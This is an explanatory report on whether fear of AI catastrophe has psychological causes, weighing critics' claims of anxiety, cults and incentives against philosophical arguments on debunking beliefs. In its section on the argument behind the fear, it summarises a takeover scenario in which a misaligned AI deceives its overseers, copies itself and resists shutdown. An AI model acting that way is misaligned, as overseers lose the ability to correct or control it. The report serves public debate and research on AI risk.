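# Psychological explanations of concern about AI catastrophe, and the evidence on who is persuaded

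## What is being claimed when fear of AI catastrophe is called psychological

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence believe it could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Many critics dispute their reasoning. Others focus less on the reasoning and attribute the belief to anxiety, paranoia, the influence of a group or a particular way of thinking. This report calls such explanations psychological framing. People had argued about the danger for years in research circles and online forums before a single resignation in September 2026 brought the dispute to a mass audience.

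### The warning and the replies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and gave his reasons on X. He had spent three years, most of them at the rival company OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two firms "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and added that this was not a marketing stunt. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested,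 though he still held equity in OpenAI. His complaint was narrower than most retellings of it. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, rather than fake, and thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

Colleagues still at Anthropic backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, in a reply reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who heads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior the employee,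 the greater the concern. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* noted that he was speaking in a personal capacity. The Indian broadcaster NDTV quoted a qualification from Hubinger that got much less attention. He said that the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about a superintelligence that arises once AI systems improve themselves. People dispute how much weight such insiders' testimony deserves.

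Coxon's post drew far more views than earlier warnings that had made much the same point, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and reached roughly 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post passed 115 million views within a day or so by Axios' count, about 19 times Leike's figure, and the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge soon put it at 140 million. (Some news reports mistakenly reported views as people, but one person can view a post many times.) Even Hubinger's reply had 37.2 million views, according to Marcus (2026) in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Lichtenberg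 doubts that the argument had improved. He points instead to the timing, since by September 2026 much of the American public had already turned against the industry over its data centres and their effect on electricity bills.

Some replies focused on the state of mind of the people giving the warning. Nathan Hamiel's *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026) described Coxon as breathing in that factory's fumes. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial in Issues & Insights, grouped Coxon's words with famous failed predictions of mass starvation and exhausted oil reserves. The conservative outlet The Daily Wire called Anthropic's employees "very neurotic and self-important" in a commentary that still urged its audience to take the concerns seriously. In October, the technology podcast Dreaming Against The Machine devoted an episode, *The AI Doom Sex Cult*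 (2026), to where the "AI doom narrative" comes from and why listeners should dismiss it.

These labels are used loosely. In medicine, psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and Hamiel offers no evidence that anybody has an illness. He attributes the fear to more ordinary causes: people have absorbed too much science fiction, they talk mostly to others who agree with them, and they get attention for saying frightening things. He also criticizes the argument on its merits, which many people who use the word "cult" do not do.

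Another reply questioned motives. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the episode a "psy op", meaning psychological warfare. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, describes the reasoning behind that suspicion. Frightening stories excite investors, and they also encourage regulation that large incumbents can afford and small rivals cannot. This account conflicts with the psychological explanation, because a person who spreads fear for profit need not believe it, while a person in the grip of anxiety or of a sect sincerely does. Evidence for one is therefore usually evidence against the other. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, combines the two by arguing that Silicon Valley's leaders cultivated a myth of their own special genius because it served them, and have since come to believe it.

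A person can reject the warning without having a theory about the people who give it. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, argues in one essay that the extinction scenario is a fantasy. In the same essay, he defends Coxon against what he regards as attempted character assassination, including a claim, made without real evidence, that Coxon was a political operative. Marcus treats the posts as useful testimony about what people inside the companies think, and then disputes those views.

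### The argument behind the fear

The most discussed argument for AI catastrophe is that people will lose control of AI. It has four premises, each open to dispute. The first is that developers will build AI systems far more capable than people, possibly soon, because AI is doing more and more of the research that improves AI. The second is that they will do so before anyone knows how to make such a system reliably pursue what its makers intend. The third is that a system that pursues something else will have both reason and ability to deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. The fourth is that people will then fail to regain control, resulting in extinction or permanent subjection to the system. A separate argument, that people could use AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, does not require AI to disobey anyone.

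Stating the premises one at a time makes it easier to see where people disagree. Hamiel rejects the first step, saying there is no evidence today of AI systems improving themselves as rapidly as the scenario needs. Hubinger says that this process is happening, and faster than Anthropic had expected. They disagree about the state of AI research, and no fact about either man's temperament would resolve that. Marcus thinks superintelligence will presumably come one day, and focuses his objection on the final step. He argues that even a hostile superintelligence would need a practical way to kill every human being, and says he has never seen anyone set one out with any sophistication. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, made a claim about the later steps only. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting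 that "we will permanently lose control" of a superintelligence if developers build one without more robust alignment. Someone could accept that and still think developers are unlikely to build one without it.

Researchers often compress their view of the whole chain into one number, which they call p(doom): the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. If the premises are taken in order, and each gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, then the probability of the whole chain is their product:

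p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

With invented figures, a person who gives every step 90% arrives at about 66%. At 60% a step the answer is 13%, and at 30% it is below 1%. So people who differ by a moderate amount at each step can end up very far apart, without any of them being irrational. (The sum covers only this route to catastrophe. Misuse by people would add to it.)

The published numbers are also harder to compare than they look. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has given 10% to 20% for human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Hamiel fairly objects to surveys that group extinction with disempowerment, and he allows that his own p(doom) is above zero if disempowerment counts.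 People also interpret the numbers differently. Inside a laboratory, as Axios observed, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Most people hear it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

### Correlation, cause and verdict

People who call fear of AI catastrophe psychological can mean any of three things. They may mean that the worry correlates with certain traits, for example that anxious people worry about AI more than calm people do. They may mean that those traits cause the worry. Or they may mean that the worry is therefore unfounded. In ordinary argument, people tend to make all three claims in one sentence.

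The claim of correlation is the easiest to test. Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five, a set of traits measured by questionnaire: openness (curiosity and a liking for new ideas), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions often and strongly. The Daily Wire's commentary uses the word as an insult, but in psychology everybody falls somewhere on the scale, and a high score is not an illness. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, from -1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise in perfect step). People tend to overestimate what a small correlation means. If neuroticism and worry about AI had a correlation of 0.3, differences in neuroticism would correspond to only 9% of the variation in worry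 (0.3 squared).

Another possible explanation, besides personality, is cognitive style, a person's habitual way of reasoning. The replies to Coxon show two different styles. The Issues & Insights editorial reasons from past frequencies, arguing that because experts have often predicted disasters that did not come, this prediction deserves little attention. Christiano reasons from a theory of what a badly aligned superintelligence would do, and the record of predictions about oil is irrelevant to that argument. Neither habit is a disorder, but the editorial's method would miss any danger that really was new, and a long theoretical argument can fail at one weak step that nobody noticed.

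An example without AI shows that the three claims are distinct. Suppose a survey in a valley below an old dam finds that more neurotic residents worry more about the dam bursting. This correlation does not establish that anxiety causes the worry. The families nearest the dam may have lived through a flood thirty years ago that left them both more anxious in general and warier of the dam. Even if anxiety does cause the worry, the worry may be well founded. Anxiety might lead some residents to read an inspection report that their calmer neighbours never open, and the report might record a crack. Judging whether the dam is safe requires evidence about the dam itself.

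Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. One survey is enough to show a correlation. Showing cause requires something such as an experiment, or repeated measurements of the same people that show the trait came before the worry and that nothing else explains both. To support the verdict, a critic has to find fault with the premises or show that the believers would have held the same belief whatever the facts were.

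Plenty of writing on the subject skips these stages. Ruby Thelot, in an essay for a programme of the Social Science Research Council, compares AI warnings with older prophecies of apocalypse and concludes from the likeness that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". Thelot infers a cause from the resemblance, and a verdict from the cause, in about one sentence. Ian Duncan's essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), is more careful than its title suggests. Duncan holds that judging the warning must begin with who is giving it, and he describes a closed subculture at length. But he allows that Coxon may be sincere, and he ends by asking for disclosure of interests, independent replication and outside oversight. These are ways to check a claim, and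 there would be little reason to ask for them if the subculture already showed whether the warning was true.

Lichtenberg separates the question of why Coxon's post spread from whether it is right. He uses Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible as people keep encountering it, and each person who repeats it adds to the effect. This mechanism does not depend on evidence and can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so neither the size of Coxon's audience nor the cascade shows whether he is right.

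Three positions have formed around these claims. One is that psychology explains the fear so well that outsiders may reasonably discount it. A second is that the causes of a belief do not refute it, and that its premises need an answer whoever holds them. A third uses psychology to explain the sceptics instead. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes rejection of the extinction argument to people's habit of refusing what does not fit their worldview, and Coxon himself told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China can help a company justify pressing ahead. Researchers can study much of this disagreement. They can test whether questionnaires about AI anxiety measure distress or partly measure the belief that AI is dangerous, and whether people who worry about catastrophe are more anxious than others or differ in personality, and by how much.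 They can also test whether concerned and sceptical experts reason differently or reason alike from different assumptions. It also matters who changes their mind after hearing the arguments, since a belief that responds to reasons is harder to attribute to temperament. Another question, which Coxon's critics and defenders both raised within a day of his post, is what a person's credentials can establish about a danger that nobody has yet seen.

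## The view that the fear is best explained by psychology

Psychological explanations are most plausible when there is little evidence. Nobody has seen a superintelligence escape human control, and a person who forecasts it may wait years to learn whether they were right. In the meantime, temperament, friends and financial interest can greatly shift their opinion. People have also expected the end of the world many times, for different reasons, and some critics infer that people are already inclined to expect it and then find reasons.

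These critics disagree about what produces the fear. Some attribute it to individual psychology, and others to incentives, close-knit groups or the way alarm spreads through a society. Each explanation predicts something different about who worries and when, so evidence for one may not support the others.

### Anxious and suspicious minds

*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* gives the most clinical version of this view. The essay was posted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where many members take AI catastrophe seriously. It starts from negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good, which probably helped our ancestors survive predators and famine. Since everyone has that bias, it cannot explain why only some people expect AI to kill us all, so the essay adds further traits to account for the difference.

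A person who reads hidden threats into ambiguous events, as people with paranoid personality disorder do, may see AI as an enemy waiting to betray its makers. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder or generalised anxiety may fix on the worst case and find it more real the more they read about it. Someone prone to schizotypal thinking, which involves unusual beliefs and some difficulty telling imagination from reality, may see AI as a god that punishes or transforms humanity. Grandiosity, an inflated sense of one's own importance, may lead a person to think they alone can warn the world. The last trait on the list, existential pessimism, can occur without a diagnosis. The writer claims that many people who worry about AI are also deeply anxious about climate change, economic collapse and social decay, and project those anxieties onto the newest technology.

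Researchers could check most of this. If suspicion drives the fear, worried people should score higher than otherwise similar people on standard questionnaires about suspiciousness. If pessimism drives it, they should also worry about dangers unrelated to AI, and should have done so before they worried about AI. If reading and fear reinforce each other, people who read less about AI should become less convinced as well as calmer. The writer recommends reading less and confining worry to 15 to 30 minutes a day, but gives no results.

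The essay contains no data on people who hold this fear. Its case rests on the resemblance between fear of an unseen, powerful intelligence and a persecutory delusion. But clinicians do not recognise a delusion by its topic alone, since a man's belief that the secret police were reading his letters could have been true in East Berlin in 1975. They also ask how the person came to the belief and whether any evidence could change it.

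The writer also weakens the diagnosis by conceding that fear of nuclear war was reasonable, because the weapons were real and observable, whereas rogue AI remains hypothetical. The rest of the essay depends on this argument about evidence, since without it the same list of traits would explain away the fear of nuclear war just as well. One reader, who did not count themselves an "AI doomer", replied that societies such as Rome have collapsed before, and that AI could cause enormous suffering without killing everybody.

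### Money, praise and consistency

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, asked why people who know a great deal about AI worry about dangers that he considers unrealistic. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his Halloween letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch, mostly discusses incentives. It includes the two that Ough described, excited investors and rules that burden competitors, including developers who release their models openly. Ng adds that frightening claims are an easy way to get attention and allow a company or a legislator to play the saviour. He also argues that new rules create customers for anyone who sells help in complying with them, and he alleges that a prominent backer of SB-1047, an AI safety bill in California, had a conflict of interest of this sort. He does not name the backer.

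In the more psychological part of the letter, Ng describes how a moderate person becomes an alarmed one. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI and receives attention or praise, so the next statement is a little stronger. After a few rounds, people feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said in public and embarrassed to retreat, which psychologists call commitment and consistency bias. A person can be sincere throughout this process. Ng's account is therefore stronger than a plain accusation of lying, because it allows for rewards to shape what people believe.

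Other critics see both sincere fear and self-interest behind warnings about AI. In an essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen divides supporters of AI restrictions into two groups, named after those in the American campaign to ban alcohol. The "Baptists" sincerely believe that AI needs restricting, while the "Bootleggers" stand to make money from the restrictions. He says the Bootleggers usually win. A commentator in Fast Company Middle East attributes both motives to the same people, the members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much effort into AI risk. The movement lost standing in 2022 when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed. The commentator believes that most effective altruists are "earnestly alarmed by AI", but accuses them of pushing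 the doomsday story too eagerly because it offered a way to regain respect.

Ng says he has watched people escalate in this way, though he gives no names or numbers. A researcher could test the claim by rating how alarmed people's public statements were over several years, then comparing people whose early warnings brought them an audience with people whose equally early warnings went unnoticed. If Ng is right, the first group should have escalated more. Comparing the ratings only with the attention each statement received would not be a fair test, because AI became far more capable over the same years, and someone who followed only the evidence might also have grown more alarmed.

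Financial motives are easier to check, and they do not fit every case. If money drove the warnings, people with a financial stake in frightening investors would warn the loudest, but Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested. A desire for attention could explain resignations, but anyone who sees a danger also wants to be heard, so this theory needs a way to tell the two motives apart.

Among the critics who write about motives, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch comes closest to offering evidence. Its *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares official documents from different years. The European Commission's list of AI risks in 2021 did not mention societal collapse. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about existential risk from an open letter that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had put out that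 May. She then praised voluntary rules designed by the American companies and, according to AlgorithmWatch, pushed some months later to weaken the EU's AI Act. Anyone can check those dates, and they support the claim that the warning spread quickly among officials and may have served the industry, but they cannot show whether the executives believed it. ChatGPT also appeared between the two documents, which gave officials another reason to reconsider AI. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, goes further and accuses the industry of using talk of a rogue AI to hide reactionary political aims.

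Ng himself does not use motives to decide who is right. He writes that he usually argues about what a policy would do rather than why its supporters back it, because any particular person's motives are hard to guess and arguments about the substance "ultimately carry the most weight".

### Cults, bubbles and prophecies

Some well-known scientists have called concern about AI a cult. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called people who predict an AI apocalypse "apocalyptic cults", according to The Decoder. He was reacting to messages from the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Some members had described months of grief, or trouble sleeping and eating. LeCun's main complaint was that prophecies of certain doom make people give up, when fear could drive them to look for solutions. He added that people should not dismiss a risk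 merely because it is frightening. He also alleged that a small number of radicals, with money from "wealthy-yet-terrified donors", had gained major influence over policymakers.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, described two opposite camps as eschatological cults, meaning cults organised around the end of the world. Some people had told him they no longer saved for retirement because they expected AI to kill them within 10 to 20 years. Others had stopped saving because they expected AI to have brought a paradise of abundance by then.

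These anecdotes show that the belief can do harm, but they are weak evidence about where it came from. Somebody chose the PauseAI messages because they were striking, and the distress in them may be a result of the belief rather than its cause. The pensions are no better as evidence, because a person convinced that they would die in fifteen years would stop saving whether the argument that convinced them was good or bad. To show that a group is a cult, a critic would need to know how it treats members who disagree, whether they held the belief before they joined, and what the leaders do when a prediction fails. LeCun and Chollet offered no evidence on any of this. One of the PauseAI members reminded the others that "experts are wrong all the time", which is a small sign that members could voice doubt.

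Chollet's second argument was that the AI of the time lacked intelligence and generality. This claim is about machines, so readers can assess it without an opinion about cults, though it may become outdated as AI improves.

Hamiel describes an "AI psychosis factory" that needs no leader. In this account, a story about robots needs something to go wrong, so audiences have seen machines rise up many times and come to think it likely. Like-minded company then reinforces the belief, and people who state it most strongly are rewarded with attention. Hamiel calls this last stage audience capture, and gives the title of a recent book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as an example. If this account is right, people who watch more dystopian films will rate catastrophe as more likely, and their estimates will fall when they spend time with people who hold a range of views. A psychologist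 could test both predictions fairly cheaply, but Hamiel does not cite any such tests.

In much of his article, though, Hamiel attacks the premises directly. He asks anyone who predicts extinction to explain how it would happen, and complains that the usual answer, that a superintelligence will "figure it out", amounts to magic. He also discusses the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI with the single goal of making paperclips consumes everything on Earth. He replies that people would notice such a factory going out of control long before it threatened the species. He then cites a report in which the research institute RAND could not show in any of its scenarios that AI would definitely threaten extinction, but could not rule it out either. Hamiel thinks believers seize on this kind of remaining uncertainty and exaggerate it. These objections do not depend on his use of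 the word "psychosis", and a defender of the extinction argument would have to answer them even if everyone who believed it were calm and had never seen a science fiction film.

The comparison with religion is older and more literary. Thelot lists more than 200 dates on which somebody expected an apocalypse, then sets out six stages that most such prophecies share: the world is corrupt, a prophet gives warning, a time of suffering follows, humanity's survival is in doubt, a higher power intervenes, and paradise arrives. Thelot matches these, in order, to six stages in the talk about AI: human bodies and minds are flawed, AI is expected to free people from these flaws, job losses bring upheaval, a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone, brilliant technologists solve the problem of alignment, and an age of abundance begins.

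The match has two weaknesses. First, the template also fits real dangers. Thelot's own secular example of the fifth stage is scientists finding a way to divert an asteroid at the last second, and a real asteroid on course for Earth would fit the template as well as a fictional one. Second, the template combines the views of people who disagree. The first, second and last stages come mainly from optimists who hope AI will transform human life, while the threat in the fourth comes from people who think AI may end it. If AI fear is a disguised religion of salvation, the most frightened people should also expect paradise, which a survey could test. Thelot does not argue against any step in the case for catastrophe.

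The history in Torres's *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026) also complicates the view that the fear is a leftover of Christian prophecy. Torres argues that for most of Western history almost everyone thought humanity indestructible. Christianity strengthened that conviction by teaching that the world as we know it would end but immortal souls would live on with God. People began to accept that the species might disappear for good only in the nineteenth century, as the faith retreated. Physicists then gave them a reason to expect it by discovering in the 1850s that usable energy runs down and realising that the Earth would one day become uninhabitable. On this account, fear of extinction grew as Christian belief about the end of the world weakened, and at least once it followed a scientific discovery. Torres speaks instead of an "existential mood", a shared sense of how likely the end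 is, which can change when people learn something new.

The resemblance to religion is closest in Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong member proposed in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Some readers found the idea so upsetting that the forum's founder banned discussion of it. Others pointed out its similarity to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case hell is real. But the usual argument for AI catastrophe does not depend on an AI that punishes anybody, so the basilisk is weak evidence about people who accept that argument.

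*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes a secular version of the comparison, much like the one in the Issues & Insights editorial. It describes alarm about AI as the latest in a series of panics, all of them wrong. In 1964 a magazine announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. In the early 1970s some writers thought the planet could not sustain four billion people, and it now has eight billion. These examples are a fair reason to be wary of confident predictions of disaster. But a list of mistaken panics leaves out the warnings that proved correct, so it can't be used to estimate how often frightening predictions come true.

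### How alarm spreads

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) presents the most carefully developed of these theories, though it is not about AI. It tries to explain why whole societies suddenly become alarmed about a danger. The theory starts from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Repetition alone can therefore make a danger seem more likely.

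People repeat the claim for two reasons. The first is that they want to be right. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl all think a waste dump is giving people cancer. Dora knows nothing about chemicals, but she reasons that her three friends cannot all be mistaken. The second reason is that they want approval. Suppose instead that Carl privately doubts the story but agrees aloud so that nobody will call him stupid or callous. Dora sees three worried people, doesn't know that one is pretending, and becomes worried herself. As more people join in, those with doubts hear fewer others express them and find it harder to speak up. Kuran and Sunstein stress that none of these people need be irrational. Someone who cannot test the water for chemicals has good reason to rely on other people's judgment.

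Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that developers built beside a disused canal containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. Local newspapers began running alarming stories in the late 1970s. A resident, Lois Gibbs, organised petitions and protests, and officials who were facing elections responded. The state paid to move 239 families, and President Carter later ordered the relocation of 700 more. In 1980 Congress passed a law setting aside $1.6 billion to clean up such sites nationwide. Yet by their account, later studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents, and nobody had proved that the waste ever posed a significant risk.

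Kuran and Sunstein call people like Gibbs availability entrepreneurs, because such people work to make one danger vivid to the public. Kuran and Sunstein think many, perhaps most, of these campaigners more or less believe what they say. The campaigners use the same mental shortcut as everyone else, and their friends tend to share their fears.

Kuran and Sunstein note that the same pressures can also lead a society to ignore a grave risk, if people keep quiet for fear of annoying someone powerful. They imagine a case in which global warming is serious but anyone who says so is treated as a fanatic. People who believe it then hide their opinion, and each silence makes the next person less likely to speak. An availability entrepreneur who breaks the silence does a public service. A cascade can therefore amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. Andreessen accepts this in *Availability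 Cascades*, where he calls the idea the most important he has met in twenty years and warns that the presence, size or absence of a cascade is no evidence of whether its topic matters. By that rule, the speed at which fear of AI has spread does not support his view that the fear belongs to "apocalypse cults".

If the theory explains concern about AI, opinion should move in jumps that do not coincide with new evidence. People should give "everyone is saying it" as a reason for their worry more often than anything about how AI works. They should also express alarm less often in anonymous surveys than in front of colleagues, where some of them are performing. The nearest thing to data is Lichtenberg's contrast between Coxon's post and earlier resignations that carried much the same message to far smaller audiences. He adds that a nearly arbitrary event, such as an algorithm showing a post to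 the right people at the right hour, can set off a cascade, and that a cascade can make agreement look wider than it is. This fits the facts about Coxon's audience, but the theory is about what people came to believe, and view counts do not measure that.

In *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) offered a rival explanation of public fear. They argued that people's views of risk reflect their cultural worldviews as well as errors in reasoning, because people tend to fear things that threaten the kind of society they want. If that applied to AI, worry should divide people along familiar cultural lines, but the first reactions to Coxon did not follow that pattern. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Two politicians are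 a very small sample, but their reactions give slightly more support to a cascade.

### Doubts among the worried

Cascades can also happen inside a small community whose members mostly talk to each other. Kuran and Sunstein describe these local cascades, and add that the isolated group may be closer to the truth than the society around it. It can be hard for members to tell whether their own group is.

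Some people who worry about AI have themselves wondered whether psychology explains their fear. In an online discussion, one of them admitted fearing that the whole concern was a kind of group mental illness. On this theory, an unhealthy attachment to abstract prediction and a distrust of powerful actors rooted in sad childhood memories had brought the group together, and its members had reinforced each other's gloom ever since. The writer gave this explanation some weight but also had a reason to doubt it, because the fear of AI seemed more sensible to them the calmer and more grounded they felt.

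If anxiety produces the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, that belief should weaken as the anxiety passes. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about their mood and their p(doom) on many days. One person's account of their own mind cannot settle the question, and it bears only on anxiety, since a person can be calm about an opinion they absorbed from their friends.

The replies disagreed about how to respond to such a doubt. One person, drawing on a rule of thumb from mental health care, suggested asking whether a line of thought is spoiling someone's enjoyment of life, and advised taking a break from the subject if it is. Another objected that people work on AI safety because of specific arguments, and that telling them to do something more enjoyable does not answer those arguments.

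## The view that the causes of a belief do not refute it

True and false beliefs both have causes, so finding out what caused a belief does not show that it is mistaken. Most philosophers accept this general objection to using psychology against a belief, but they allow exceptions. Much of the dispute over psychological framing is about whether fear of AI catastrophe is one of them.

### Explaining an error before finding one

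In the 1940s the British writer C. S. Lewis illustrated the objection with a bank balance. Suppose he has done his accounts and believes he has plenty of money, but a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend could study Lewis's character for years and still not know whether the money was there. He has to check the sum. If it is wrong, it makes sense to ask why Lewis got it wrong, and the reason may be wishful thinking. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis complains that people now skip the checking, assume that a man is wrong, and go straight to explaining "how he became so silly".

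Lewis called this habit Bulverism, after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Ezekiel hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he says so only because he is a man. The boy concludes, in a passage that Worldview Bulletin quotes, that "refutation is no necessary part of argument". The father's claim is true, and his being a man has no bearing on that. In an essay in the John Locke Foundation's *That's Not an Argument* (2019), James Meigs takes Bulver as a stand-in for the Freudians and Marxists of Lewis's day.

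Logicians use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. In an example from LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, somebody decides that a senator's reasons must be bad because she got the idea from a dream. In a real case, Nazi Germany passed the first public smoking ban, and its scientists were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry drew attention to that history, according to *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog that challenges the usual view of the fallacy. Smoking causes cancer regardless of the ban's Nazi origin.

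Philosophers of science make a related distinction between how someone arrives at an idea and what justifies it. Ward's *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (2010) dates the distinction's wide acceptance to a 1938 book by Hans Reichenbach. On this view, even if Hamiel is right that people first pictured rogue AI because of films, that would not help determine whether developers can control a superintelligence.

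Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this objection to global catastrophes long before the present dispute. He is one of the best-known people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, and he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His chapter *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* mostly describes errors that people make when they think about disasters, but it ends by cautioning against misusing that knowledge. Yudkowsky (2008) argues that a critic who suspects a psychological error should first refute the factual errors that follow from it, and that if there are none, the psychology hardly matters. He thinks psychology is tempting because a person who knows a little of it can join an argument without technical expertise.

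Yudkowsky gives the example of a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilisation. A reviewer might call the book apocalyptic and a symptom of its author's inability to cope with modern technology. That could be fair criticism of a novel, but anyone who wants to know the yearly probability of an asteroid strike has to study astronomy and the historical record. He applies the same reasoning to how quickly a machine's intelligence might grow. Some people find a slow rise the more mature and sophisticated scenario, but he regards the speed as a technical question, not a matter of taste.

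He does find some psychological criticism useful, such as accusing somebody of the conjunction fallacy, which means judging several things together to be more likely than one of them alone. A critic who says this naturally goes on to list the details that lower the combined probability. In the case of AI, the critic would say which of the four premises behind the fear is doubtful and by how much, which soon brings the conversation back to AI, whereas calling somebody neurotic does not identify a weak premise.

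Lewis held the same rule and had no stake in AI, though a sceptic might say that it suits Yudkowsky because it protects his own side from an awkward kind of criticism. Yudkowsky also turns that criticism on himself, and writes that people should watch themselves most closely for bias. He recalls once giving a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, and says it now seems to him "complete gibberish".

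In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) also judge sceptics' arguments on their merits. They restate three popular objections as explicit premises and give almost no weight to who made them. One objection is that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI companies, lets their executives dominate policy and so distracts from harms that AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the talk caused the investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry. A sceptic could point out that Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but would still need to explain what is wrong with the reply.

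### When a cause does count against a belief

Some causes do discredit a belief. If a woman decides whether to believe something by flipping a coin, anyone can tell that her belief is unjustified without examining the subject, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the facts were.

Other causes support a belief. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory both causes his belief and is a good reason for it. So "you only believe that because of X" can be a criticism or a defence, depending on how X relates to the truth of the belief.

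Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, explains how the causes of a belief can count against it. He writes about the evolutionary origins of moral beliefs but presents the form of argument as a general one. A debunking argument has two premises. The causal premise is that a certain process explains why a person holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that the process is "off track", meaning that it does not follow the truth. The conclusion is that the person's belief is unjustified.

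For the argument to succeed, three conditions have to hold:

- The cause must be insensitive to the truth. Kahane's example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would admire him just as much if he had done the opposite.
- The cause must be what actually sustains the belief. If Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics, but his modest musical talent is no objection to relativity.
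- No independent reasons for the belief may remain. A person can come to a belief for a bad reason and afterwards find good ones, which then hold it up.

Some people have suggested that Karl Marx's theory of alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to reject the theory on that ground alone. The disease might only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had separate reason to believe, or it might have led him to look for reasons and find good ones. The diagnosis would discredit his belief only if the disease had also shaped his reasons, so that he would have found some argument convincing regardless of its quality. Kahane calls this rationalisation, as distinct from justification after the fact.

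A person can also have good reasons for a belief and not use them. Turri's *Believing For a Reason* describes a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent grounds for thinking the defendant guilty, but ignores them and believes he is guilty because a coin came up heads. Her belief is true and well supported by the evidence, but she is wrong to base it on the coin. Similarly, a person who fears AI catastrophe could be able to recite the standard argument but be convinced by something else.

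Even a successful debunking argument shows only that someone is not justified in believing a claim, which may still be true. Kahane adds that such arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute, and that anyone who uses one should first check that the same influence did not shape their own opinion.

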